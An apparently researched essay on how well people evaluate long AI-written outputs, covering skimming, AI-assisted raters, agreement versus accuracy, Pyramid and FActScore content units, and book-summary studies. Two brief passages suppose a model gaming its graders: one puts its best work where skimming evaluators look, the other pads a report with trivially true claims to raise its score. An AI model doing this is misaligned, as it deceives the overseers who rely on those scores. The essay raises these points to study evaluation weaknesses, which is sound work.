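The report's 20,000 words take about 89 minutes to read at 225 words a minute, not counting time spent on its sources. Suppose the evaluator has 45 minutes. To see what she might miss, assume that 80 of the 400 claims are main points and 320 are details, and that two of the eight errors are in main points. Also assume she reads 80% of the main points but only 40% of the details, because main points tend to come early in paragraphs.

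| | Claims | Claims she reads | Errors | Errors she reads, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main points | 80 | 64 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Details | 320 | 128 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Total | 400 | 192 | 8 | 4.0 |

She reads about half of the eight errors. If she detects 39% of those, as Shafto's proofreaders did with errors of meaning, she would find one or two. She would probably find fewer, because she is skimming and doesn't open the sources.

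The reader is even less likely to catch a contradiction, because she has to read both statements. If she has a 40% chance of reading each detail, and reading one doesn't affect her chance of reading the other, she reads both 16% of the time (0.40 × 0.40). Students in a study by Glenberg and colleagues found about half of the contradictions in three-paragraph texts. At that rate she would catch about 8% of contradictions between details, and probably fewer when the two statements are 32 pages apart.

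Skimming works better for larger questions. In 45 minutes the evaluator can probably tell whether the report answers the request, what it recommends, and whether it leaves out a whole topic, such as costs. She is more likely to miss a qualification at the end of a paragraph, a wrong chart label or a weak final chapter. Because she chose what to read, she also can't safely double the errors she found to estimate the total, as she could if she had checked a random half of the claims. If developers train a model on verdicts like hers, it could learn to put its best work at the start of each paragraph and produce worse work elsewhere.

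### Reading a summary instead

An evaluator can also ask an AI model to shorten the text. Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this for their human raters in *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, which compared ways of producing long texts for training models. They took 15 responses from each method, ranging from 2,000 to 8,000 words. For each response, GPT-4o wrote a summary of about 400 words, followed by an analysis of strengths and weaknesses. Raters then scored the response from 1 to 10, considering qualities such as accuracy, consistency and clarity. The researchers told them to use the summary and analysis only for reference and to judge independently. Responses from Quan and colleagues' own method scored higher than those from the other methods.

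All the raters had this help, so we can't tell from the scores how much it influenced them. The analysis is the more worrying part because it gave raters an opinion on the question they had to answer. A rater facing 8,000 words could easily have based most of the score on it, whatever the instructions said, so the human scores might partly reflect GPT-4o's opinion. Quan and colleagues also used GPT-4o as an automatic judge of the models they trained, scoring almost the same qualities. Any agreement between the human and automatic scores would therefore be weaker evidence than it looked.

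A summary without any analysis would still leave out most of what an evaluator needs to check. A 400-word summary is a fifth the length of a 2,000-word response, but only 2% the length of the 20,000-word report. At ten words per claim, it has room for 40 of the report's 400 claims. If it gives only one of the clinic's conflicting patient figures, the evaluator won't see the contradiction. A summary can also introduce errors that the evaluator may blame on the report. The same risks apply when a model summarizes an agent's actions.

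Evaluators could use such help more safely by scoring the work before they read the model's opinion of it, and by using the summary as a guide to where things are in the text. A model could also collect every passage about the same subject, so that the two patient figures appear side by side. The students Glenberg and colleagues tested often missed contradictions even between neighbouring sentences, so adding a direct question about how many patients the clinic treated would probably help.

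## Agreement and accuracy as outputs get longer

Suppose an evaluator checks every claim in the 400-claim report and has an 80% chance of catching each of the eight errors, independently of the others. On average she finds 6.4 of them, but her chance of finding all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

She also has a 1% chance of marking any given correct claim as wrong. With 392 correct claims, that produces about four false alarms. She would do much better on a shorter report with the same share of errors:

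| Claims | Errors | Chance of finding every error | False alarms, on average | Chance of finding every error with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 80% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 100 | 2 | 64% | 1.0 | 24% |
| 200 | 4 | 41% | 2.0 | 6% |
| 400 | 8 | 17% | 3.9 | 0.3% |

She judges 98.6% of the claims correctly at every length. But a verdict on the whole report can depend on all of those judgments. If she rejects any report in which she marks an error, she will reject about 40% of flawless reports with 50 claims and 98% of flawless reports with 400. A rule that allowed a certain number of marked errors per hundred claims would treat the two lengths more evenly.

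Longer work products can also get better ratings if evaluators take length as a sign of quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a test using legal work, people tended to prefer the better of two outputs. The paper attributes about 66% of the above-chance part of that preference to a statistical association with length. Better outputs in that dataset were usually longer, so this doesn't show that people were biased.

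A second, equally good evaluator working independently would agree with the first on 97% of the claims in the 400-claim report, mostly because neither marks the correct ones. Their kappa would be only 0.49, and their lists of errors would almost never be identical. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), a test of when AI systems should use remembered user preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0, because someone who accepts everything would agree that often with the other annotator by chance.

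### Shared blind spots and falling detection

The 17% figure assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch. In practice, some are probably hard for everyone. Suppose every evaluator always catches six of the eight errors but has only a 20% chance of catching each of the other two. The average detection rate is still 80%, but the results change:

| | All errors equally easy to catch | Two errors hard for everyone |
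|---|---|---|
| One evaluator finds all eight | 17% | 4% |
| Three evaluators find all eight between them | 94% | 24% |
| Two evaluators agree about an error, on average | 68% | 92% |

Evaluators who share a blind spot agree more often than evaluators who don't, but adding more of them improves accuracy less. Someone who looked only at agreement would think they were the more reliable group.

The evaluator could also catch a smaller share of errors as a report goes on. If each quarter of the report contains two errors, and she catches 80% of them in the first quarter, 70% in the second, 60% in the third and 50% in the fourth, she finds 5.2 of the eight on average. Her chance of finding all eight is about 3%.

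Blanchard, Selker and colleagues (2026) measured how length affects a very simple checking task in *Usable String Matching by Humans through Overlaid Presentation*. Across two experiments, 178 volunteers had 30 seconds to decide whether two strings of text were identical. In the main experiment, when the strings were side by side and differed by one random character, people failed 6% of the time with five characters, 14% with 15 characters and 29% with a short paragraph of nonsense words. Since there was only one difference at each length, failures rose because it became harder to find. The time limit explains some of this, since eight of the 29 failures on paragraphs were people who ran out of time. Comparing characters is also very different from checking a claim against a source, so the size of the increase may not apply to reports.

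### Agreement on longer texts

In *The Next Chapter*, Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) had people score AI-written and human-written stories from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Three people scored each story, and the researchers correlated each person's scores with the average of the other two. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for paid crowdworkers and the second is for 15 university volunteers, who scored a different set of stories.

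| Quality | 5 sentences | 10 sentences | About 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.81 / 0.54 | 0.70 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.41 |
| Relevance to the title | 0.79 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.47 |
| Common sense | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.59 / 0.37 |
| Fluency | 0.64 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.36 | 0.46 / 0.36 |
| Interest | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.35 |

The crowdworkers agreed with each other most about the shortest stories and least about the longest for all five qualities. The pattern was weaker among the volunteers, who agreed most about the middle-length stories for three of the five.

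These groups of stories differed in more than length. The shortest were about everyday events, the middle group was fiction from Reddit, and the longest were news stories. The range of quality also differed. For example, the volunteers' average relevance scores ranged from about 2.1 to 4.1 across the sources of the ten-sentence stories, but only from 3.6 to 4.5 for the news stories. People agree more easily when some of the work is clearly better. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts judging AI research systems agreed substantially more when the systems clearly differed in quality.

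Translation researchers have much more data, because the annual WMT competition compares translation systems. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) analysed over 26,000 scores for whole documents from 2019 and 2020. In 2020, evaluators could see the whole document while they scored its sentences, and they agreed less on the overall score for longer documents. In 2019, evaluators scored the sentences one at a time and saw the whole document only at the end. Agreement that year levelled off for the longest documents, where it was higher than in 2020.

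The fact that agreement held up is probably not a point in favour of the 2019 method. The time evaluators spent on the overall score stopped rising once documents passed 20 sentences. Grundkiewicz and colleagues suspect that evaluators faced with so much text gave up and chose safe, similar scores. If so, they agreed because they were reading less carefully. The two years also used different documents, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

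One other study provides weak evidence that agreement is lower on longer texts. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), people checked whether sources supported several kinds of AI-written text, and generally agreed least on summaries. The researchers suggested that this was because the summaries were longer, but the task also differed.

Only three studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to come close to varying length while keeping the task the same. They include the string-matching experiments, and none asked for a verdict on a 40-page report.

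*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) divided translated passages into three groups by length and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa. When professional translators marked errors in two Chinese-to-English translations side by side, alpha was 0.32 for passages averaging 13 words, 0.22 for 28 words and 0.17 for 53 words. When they saw one translation at a time, there was no clear trend (0.22, 0.17 and 0.20). For English-to-German, agreement was also highest on the shortest passages when translators saw two translations side by side, but not when they saw one at a time. Each group had 34 to 74 passages, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

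In the third study, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026), ten professional translators judged translated passages either alone or within a full document. They marked almost the same number of errors per passage, 2.36 alone and 2.31 within a document. With the full document, their agreement (alpha) was higher for document scores (0.19 rather than 0.15) but lower for passage scores (0.15 rather than 0.17).

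The researchers also built inconsistent documents by combining passages from different translation systems. The translators scored these about as highly as the consistent ones. But when raters compared a consistent version with a mixed one and had to choose which read like the work of a single translator, they picked the consistent one 87% of the time. People could therefore see the problem, but the scoring form covered one passage at a time and had no place to report it. Evaluators using a similar form could agree perfectly about a long report without ever mentioning that its chapters contradict each other.

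These studies suggest that agreement often, but not always, falls as outputs get longer. They don't show how far it would fall over a long report.

### Near-perfect agreement and missed errors

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) found that evaluators can agree almost perfectly and still miss many errors. The study used 32 amateur stories from Reddit, with three AI-written summaries of each. The stories averaged 767 words and the summaries 139, so evaluators could easily read everything.

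Three freelancers judged whether each sentence of each summary was faithful to the story. This method built on work by Krishna and colleagues, who had found that people agree more about small pieces of a summary than about the whole. The freelancers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85. The researchers counted a summary as unfaithful if at least two freelancers rejected the same sentence, which gave 35 unfaithful summaries out of 96. With agreement that high, researchers would normally treat these labels as correct.

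Instead, three of the paper's authors, who had experience in faithfulness research, judged all the summaries before seeing anyone else's labels. At first, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries. They discussed the rest until they reached a shared verdict, and the whole process took about ten hours. They judged 43 summaries unfaithful, including 19 that the freelancers had passed. But they missed 11 that the freelancers had caught.

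The researchers then told GPT-4 to suggest inconsistencies in each summary, and didn't allow it to answer that there were none. Three new freelancers read the suggestions, wrote why they agreed or disagreed with each one, and then judged the summary. They flagged 65 summaries, including 36 that the first freelancers had passed.

To build a better answer key, the authors accepted every summary that either they or the first freelancers had judged unfaithful. They then reviewed the machine-assisted errors by hand. The published figures imply this breakdown of the 36 extra summaries:

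- The authors had already judged 15 of them unfaithful, though not necessarily for the same reason.
- They upheld 6 more.
- They rejected the other 15, or 42%, as false alarms.

In one of the real errors, a summary had the same man reject and insult the main character, when in the story one man rejects her and his husband insults her. In a spurious case, GPT-4 persuaded the freelancers that a character, Hope, wasn't a victim of a curse, because it was aimed at her father. But Hope says in the story that it was also her curse.

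The final key contained 60 unfaithful summaries and 36 faithful ones:

| Evaluators | Unfaithful summaries found | Faithful summaries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers judging sentences | 35 of 60 (58%) | 0 |
| The paper's authors | 43 of 60 (72%) | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 of 60 (83%) | 15 of 36 (42%) |

The zeros are true by definition, because the authors accepted everything in the first two rows. The key may also still be missing errors. The first freelancers and the authors caught 24 of the same unfaithful summaries. If the two groups missed errors independently, there would be about 63 unfaithful summaries in total (35 × 43 ÷ 24). If some errors were hard for both groups to catch, the true number is probably higher.

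The freelancers who agreed almost perfectly missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, while the authors, who disagreed much more at first, missed 17. The authors judged whole summaries rather than sentences, which usually lowers agreement, but they also discussed their judgments, so anyone who had noticed an error could point it out to the others. Subbiah and colleagues found that the errors everyone caught tended to concern main events, while missed errors were often small details or distortions of meaning.

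Weaker evaluators would have missed even more errors. In an early test, workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk passed 97% of the summaries, while freelancers from Upwork, the site the researchers later used, passed 64%.

An incomplete answer key can make automatic graders look better than they are. Against the first freelancers' labels, the best automatic method scored 67% and the paper's authors scored 69%, where each score averages accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries. Someone using only those labels might have concluded that the automatic method was as good as an expert. Against the expanded key, the automatic method scored 65% and the authors scored 86%, though the authors' score is somewhat inflated because their own verdicts went into the key.

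Machine help did not always lead people to find more errors. In a smaller test with 33 summaries, freelancers who first read a critique by Claude gave verdicts that matched the expanded key no better than chance, while other freelancers who judged the same summaries without help scored 74%.

### Why evaluators disagree

Two evaluators might disagree about a long report because one missed an error, they weigh the same errors differently, or they have different standards for what counts as an error. An agreement figure combines all three. A simple way to separate them is to show each evaluator the other's marks. The cause is a missed error if she says she hadn't noticed it, different weighting if she had noticed it but didn't think it should change the verdict, and different standards if she thinks the passage is fine.

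Missed errors probably account for much of the disagreement on long work, since every extra page gives people more to miss. Professional translators are inconsistent even with themselves. Song and colleagues examined pairs of translations that shared some of the same words, where a translator had marked those words as an error in at least one. In Chinese-to-English work, translators marked the words in both translations only 27% of the time when judging them one at a time, but 68% of the time when they saw them side by side. The same words may sometimes be wrong in one translation and right in another, but that can't explain the increase.

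*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared annotators from the WMT competition with better-qualified ones who used a nearly identical method. The better-qualified annotators marked about five times as many errors per passage (3.34 compared with 0.65) and spent over four times as long on each passage. They probably caught more errors, but they may also have been stricter. The counts alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed to the difference.

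Differences in weighting matter most when evaluators give an overall judgment. One evaluator may reject the 400-claim report because its main cost figure is wrong, while another notices the same mistake but approves the report for its clear analysis. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, experts ranked research systems and also scored them on separate criteria. Some experts' rankings matched their own scores much better than others' did, so adding up the criteria can't always reproduce an expert's overall judgment. Researchers can remove this source of disagreement by fixing the weights in advance. Song and colleagues counted most major errors as 5 points and most minor ones as 1. Fixed weights make scores easier to compare, but any mistake in the weights affects every evaluator's scores.

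Evaluators' standards can differ even on grammar. Xie and colleagues were surprised by the low agreement on fluency, and found that some crowdworkers were much stricter about grammar than others. Clearer instructions and shared practice examples should reduce this kind of disagreement, but they won't help someone notice an error deep in a long document.

When disagreement comes from missed errors, a majority vote can discard correct findings. Suppose three independent evaluators each have an 80% chance of detecting an error and a 1% chance of wrongly marking a correct claim. If a manager keeps only the claims that at least two evaluators marked, there is a 42% chance that the list includes all eight errors in the 400-claim report. Keeping every marked claim raises that chance to 94%, but the list then also includes about 12 false alarms. Someone has to recheck about 20 claims, far less work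 than checking all 400 again. If two of the errors are hard for everyone to detect, though, there is a 76% chance that even this longer list is missing at least one of them.

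## Judging a summary one content unit at a time

An evaluator who gives a whole summary one score has to decide for herself what to check and how much each point should count. With content units, someone decides in advance what to check. The evaluator answers the same yes-or-no question about each clause or claim, and the score is the share that pass, sometimes with preset weights for importance.

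### The Pyramid method

In the early 2000s, the Document Understanding Conference, a competition for summarization systems, scored each summary against a single human-written summary. For each point in the human summary, judges estimated what percentage of it the new summary expressed. They agreed with their own earlier judgments only 82% of the time. Scores also depended on which human summary was used, because good writers often pick different facts. Some human summaries scored as low as 0.1, while some machine summaries scored 0.5.

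Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), proposed using several human summaries and letting the overlap between them show which facts matter. The method has five steps:

1. Several people summarize the same source at the same length.
2. An annotator marks the content units in these reference summaries and groups those that mean the same thing, even if the wording differs.
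3. Each unit gets a weight equal to the number of reference summaries that contain it.
4. The annotator finds the units in the new summary and adds up their weights.
5. She divides this total by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units.

In one test, four people summarized news reports about the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. All four wrote that two Libyans had been accused, so this unit had a weight of 4. Three gave the year of the indictment, 1991, so this unit had a weight of 3. Few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one, which gives the pyramid its shape.

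Suppose four reference summaries contain 20 different units, and a new summary contains six units, one of which isn't in any of the references:

| Weight | Units in the pyramid | Units in the new summary | Units in the best six-unit summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (not in the pyramid) | – | 1 | 0 |
| **Total weight** | | **13** | **19** |

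The score is 13 ÷ 19 = 0.68. Five different summaries could reach the maximum of 19, since any of the five units with a weight of 2 could fill the last place. The method thus allows for more than one ideal summary.

The formula works only if summaries are about the same length. A summary with a single unit of weight 4 would get a perfect score of 4 ÷ 4 = 1. This didn't matter in the competition, where every summary had about 100 words.

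The number of reference summaries matters more. One summary of news about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three references but 0.52 against nine, because it left out several facts that had low weights with three references and high weights with nine, such as the collapse of the airline's rescue talks with Cathay Pacific. Nenkova and Passonneau treated the nine-reference scores as correct and checked how often smaller pyramids ranked two summaries differently. This happened 35% of the time with one reference. With five, it happened 10% of the time, mostly because the smaller pyramid showed a tie where the nine-reference scores differed.

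Five 100-word summaries take little work to write, and researchers can reuse them for every system they test. But five experts would need weeks to write their own versions of a 40-page report, and few people would pay for that to judge one AI-written report.

### Cheaper versions

Later researchers kept the units but dropped some of the expert work. In *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to each copy eight short statements from the reference summaries. The researchers drew 32 statements per topic from the resulting list, and five workers judged whether a new summary contained each one. Nobody had to group or weight the statements. A fact that appeared in several references was on the list several times, so it was more likely to be drawn.

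On data from the 2006 competition, the results correlated 0.74 with full Pyramid scores, compared with 0.60 for experts who gave each summary one overall score. On the 2005 data, the two methods tied at 0.81. The workers' scores changed by 10% on average in a second run, compared with 24% in an earlier study where workers gave overall scores. But for some topics, the 32 statements missed important information, which lowered scores unfairly.

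In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) simplified the method further. They used one reference summary for each document, wrote its "atomic content units" themselves, and weighted every unit equally. Online workers then checked whether each unit appeared in summaries from 28 systems. The resulting dataset, RoSE, contains 22,000 summary-level judgments. Agreement between workers (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 when workers scored whole summaries from 1 to 5.

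The same study provides a better argument for units than the agreement figures. Workers were asked to rate how well summaries from 12 systems covered the original article, once with the article and once without it. The systems' average ratings under the two conditions correlated at 0.93, so hiding the article barely changed how the systems compared. Both sets of ratings also rose with the length of the summary.

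However, the two approaches can reach opposite conclusions. In a smaller comparison of four systems, GPT-3 received the highest overall ratings but the lowest unit score. The evaluators may have liked GPT-3's writing style, since they also preferred its summaries when they rated them without seeing the article. But with only one reference, a system also loses credit for choosing different facts that are just as important, which is why Nenkova and Passonneau had used several.

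### Finding omissions and finding false statements

All of these units come from reference summaries, so they show what a new summary leaves out but are little help in finding false statements. In the worked example, the sixth unit in the new summary had no weight because no reference contained it. The score would be the same whether that unit was a true but minor detail or made up.

To find false statements, evaluators need units from the output itself. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied this idea to biographies of 183 people written by three AI systems of the time. An AI model first divided each biography into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each, and people corrected the list. Other people then marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. The score is:

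FActScore = supported facts ÷ all facts checked

Judging whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT scored 58%. When two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of one system's facts that annotators had marked as unsupported and found three of the labels wrong, typically because the information was in Wikipedia but not on the person's own page.

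For all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were wrong more often than facts near the beginning. Skimmers spend the least time on the later parts of a text, so they would tend to miss the parts where errors are most common.

The work cost $4 per biography, each with 26 to 41 facts. At the same price per fact, checking the 400-claim report would cost about $40 to $60. At three minutes per claim and the study's wages of $15 to $25 an hour, it would cost $300 to $500. The higher estimate is probably more realistic for claims that cite research papers.

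FActScore measures precision, while scores based on reference summaries mostly measure recall. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that says her father removed her from the line of succession, but not how she got back into it and became queen. Every unit passes because the individual facts are accurate, even though the most important event is missing. To catch a gap like this in the 400-claim report, an evaluator would need a second list of units, drawn up from the request and the sources before reading the report.

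### LongEval: clauses compared with whole summaries

In the LongEval study, Krishna and colleagues tested whether judging one content unit at a time helps with longer summaries. They first surveyed 162 papers on systems that write summaries of 150 words or more. In 119 of them (73%), nobody had evaluated any long summaries by hand. In the rest, researchers rarely gave enough detail for others to check the work, and they released the raw data for only two papers.

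The study then compared two ways of judging faithfulness in 120 summaries. Some evaluators gave each summary one score. Others judged every clause as faithful (1) or not (0), and the summary's score was the average:

faithfulness of summary = sum of clause judgments ÷ number of clauses

Three people judged each summary under each method. The table shows the standard deviation of their scores on a 100-point scale, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

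| Summaries | One overall score | Average of clause judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories (SQuALITY) | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles (PubMed) | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with systems prevented from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The improvement is real but easy to overrate. For the stories, the overall scores came from an earlier study, so the evaluators were different as well as the method. Averaging across clauses also reduces the spread by itself. Suppose three people judge a summary of 25 clauses at random, with an 80% chance of marking each clause faithful. The standard deviation of their scores would be about √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 25) = 0.08, or 8 points, close to the figures in the right-hand column. Similar scores therefore don't show that evaluators found the same errors.

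Both methods also ranked the systems in the same order, though each set had only three to rank, counting the human writers. For finding the best system, the main benefit of judging clauses is a more certain answer from the same number of summaries. Judging clauses is more useful for correcting or approving a particular summary, because an overall score of 70 doesn't show where the errors are.

Another experiment gives better evidence that people can judge clauses well. Krishna and colleagues planted wrong names and reversed meanings in 50 clauses and left 50 others intact. They also tested whether evaluators did better with hints, which were highlighted source passages related to the clause.

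| Hints | Accuracy | Agreement (kappa) | Median seconds per clause | First five clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 | 116 |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 0.64 | 48 | 85 |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40 | 60 |

People reliably found the planted errors without help, though real errors may be subtler. Even perfect hints didn't make people more accurate. Hints saved time only on the first few clauses, before people knew the story. They might save more time in a 400-claim report that cites a new source every few lines, because evaluators would keep meeting unfamiliar material.

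Evaluators said the hints worked best when a summary was mostly correct and close to the source's wording. The hints helped less with unsupported clauses, because there was no supporting passage to highlight. To reject a clause with confidence, evaluators had to search the rest of the source themselves, and nearly all used keyword searches. Most thought it essential to read the whole source first.

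### Units that matter more than others

FActScore and LongEval both give every unit the same weight. The 400-claim report therefore scores 98% whichever eight of its claims are wrong.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much this matters. They took AI-written answers to 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o make two altered versions of each, one without the most important fact and one with that fact wrong. For example, an answer about Geronimo's tribe changed from Apache to Sioux. GPT-4o also labelled some claims as vital to the question. For questions with a single correct answer, the average scores were:

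| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are supported (FActScore) | 83% | 83% | 77% |
| Vital claims that are supported | 73% | 72% | 49% |
| Vital facts from the sources that the answer includes | 52% | 27% | 37% |

FActScore fell by only six points when the answer was wrong and did not fall when the answer was missing. Counting only vital claims was enough to detect wrong answers, but missing answers showed up clearly only in the last measure, which draws its units from the sources.

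Weighting worked less well for open-ended requests such as biographies. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical answer as vital, so one wrong fact again had little effect on the score. A stricter rule, which rejects any answer with an unsupported vital claim, rejected 90% of the wrong single-answer responses but also 45% of the originals, though some of those may have deserved rejection. GPT-4o labelled and checked the claims throughout, so the experiment tests the formulas, not whether human evaluators would notice the errors.

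Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from. *MAD-Fact*, a 2025 proposal, returns to the Pyramid approach but uses reference answers written by AI models, and gives a claim more weight when more of the answers include it. This costs little, but it measures what models usually mention, and they may all leave out the same thing. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) use a model to extract facts from the sources and rate each for relevance to the question and importance to the topic. They found that AI systems covered the important facts better than the full set of facts. For a commissioned report, the person who asked for it can more simply mark the claims that her decision depends on, and evaluators can report errors in those separately.

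### Claims that lose their meaning

A claim can change meaning outside its original sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, imagine a text that says John Smith defended government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles. The unit "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a checker who finds that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare might mark it false, although the original sentence was true.

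The opposite can also happen. If a text describes a political adviser named Miller as the architect of an immigration policy, a careless split could produce the claim that Miller has been described as an architect. A checker could then wrongly confirm that claim with an article about a different Miller who designs buildings.

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that people can't reliably tell in advance whether a claim has enough context. They propose checking the claim twice, once as written and once with as much context as possible. The missing context matters if the verdict changes. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a similar second check, in which each small claim appears alongside the full claim it came from.

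Adding context to every unit creates a different problem, because one wrong detail can then make the whole unit fail. The statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, would get no credit if only the year were wrong. Splitting it into several units would leave a population figure that nobody can check without knowing the year and the territory. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, keep the core claim together with its qualifiers during the check but score each part separately, so a wrong year loses one point out of three. On the FActScore biographies, this made little difference to the overall results. With the main model they tested, the scores differed from the human ones by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 and 9.0 for two rival methods. Scoring the parts separately is more useful for showing an evaluator which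 part of a claim is wrong.

Human evaluators can avoid much of this trouble if they see each unit highlighted in the original text, because the context is then visible and nobody has to write it into the claim.

### Where to split

Dividing a text into content units has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York contains two claims, but someone could keep dividing it until they reached "California exists". Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote detailed instructions for dividing German administrative documents and revised them several times. Annotators still disagreed about how finely to split sentences and whether to repeat conditions in each unit. Only three documents had two human annotators, so the evidence about people is thin, but the AI models in the study also disagreed.

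Different splits produce different scores. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *QAPyramid*, divided the reference summaries that Liu, Fabbri and colleagues had used into question-and-answer pairs, such as who developed a vaccine. This gave 17 units per summary instead of 11, and every system they could compare scored higher:

| System | Score with 11 units | Score with 17 units |
|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 0.43 | 0.56 |
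| BRIO-Ext | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| MatchSum | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| BART | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PEGASUS | 0.35 | 0.46 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that smaller units give credit for partly correct statements. With smaller units, a summary that says a vaccine took 30 years to develop, but not who developed it, gets some credit. The order of the systems stayed the same apart from ties. So changing the units can leave the ranking of systems the same, as long as every system is scored with the same units.

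An approval rule such as "at least 98% of claims must be supported" is much less reliable. If someone divides the same text of the 400-claim report into 800 units and the number of unsupported units stays the same, the error rate falls from 2% to 1%. A model trained to maximize the score could also lower its error rate by adding obvious statements that are sure to pass.

The rules for checking units can matter more than the rules for splitting them. Min and colleagues' human checkers found support in Wikipedia for 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. Jafari and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4o mini, write about the same 183 people, and their automatic checker found support in Wikipedia for only 13% of its claims. The newer model is unlikely to have been that much worse. The automatic checker used only passages that software had retrieved, so it probably marked many true claims as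 unsupported because the evidence was elsewhere.

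## Judging summaries of whole books

The checkers in the FActScore study could look up each fact about a person in Wikipedia. But an evaluator has to read a new novel to check a summary's claim that its heroine never forgave her brother. A typical novel has about 90,000 words and takes nearly seven hours to read at normal speed, while its summary takes a couple of minutes.

Researchers could avoid paying people to read whole books by choosing famous ones that many people have already read. But famous books, and many summaries of them, are almost certainly in the models' training data, so a model might write a good summary without using the text it was given.

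Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 well-known works, both from the full text and from memory, given only the title and author. The same two models then judged which summaries were more complete. Summaries from the full text won on average, but summaries from memory usually won for *Ulysses* and sometimes won easily for *The Count of Monte Cristo*. A high score on a famous book is therefore weak evidence that a model can summarize a new one.

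Models did less well from memory on a larger set of 150 older novels. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' summaries of these novels with the plot summaries people wrote for Wikipedia. When the models had only the title and author, 23% of their sentences didn't match any chapter of the book, compared with 5% when they had the full text.

### Hiring people who have already read the book

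For FABLES, Kim and colleagues wanted books that were new to the models but not to the evaluators. They recruited 14 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, asked which recent books they had read, and bought 26 of them. Most were romances, fantasies and thrillers from 2023 or early 2024, although two were older, so the models may have seen those. The study then had five steps:

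1. Five AI models each summarized every book, working through it in sections when it was too long to process at once. This produced 130 summaries.
2. GPT-4 divided the summaries into 3,158 claims, about 24 per summary.
3. One reader per book judged the claims from all five summaries, which came in random order. She marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify.
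4. She looked for quotations to support her verdicts, using a searchable copy of the book beside the list of claims. Readers found some evidence for all but 107 claims.
5. She commented on each summary as a whole, including what it left out.

Judging the summaries of each book took about 11 hours and paid the reader $200, for a total of $5,200 across all the books. Readers spent over five minutes per claim, even though they already knew the book. Reading the books for the study would have added nearly seven hours each, or about 60% more time. With only one summary per book, reading would have made up about three-quarters of the work, so using people who already knew the book would have saved a much larger share of the time.

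Even setting aside the time it takes to read a whole book, few researchers can afford to hire people to judge the summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) used human evaluators for the summaries of only one book because hiring several people to read more would have cost too much.

Having one reader judge all five summaries makes the comparison between models fairer, since a lenient reader is lenient towards all of them. The absolute figures are less reliable, because the verdicts on most books depend on one person.

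### What the readers found

The models are from early 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model | Claims judged faithful | Summaries criticized for omissions | Summaries criticized for chronology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 81% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 85% | 50% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 65% | 62% |

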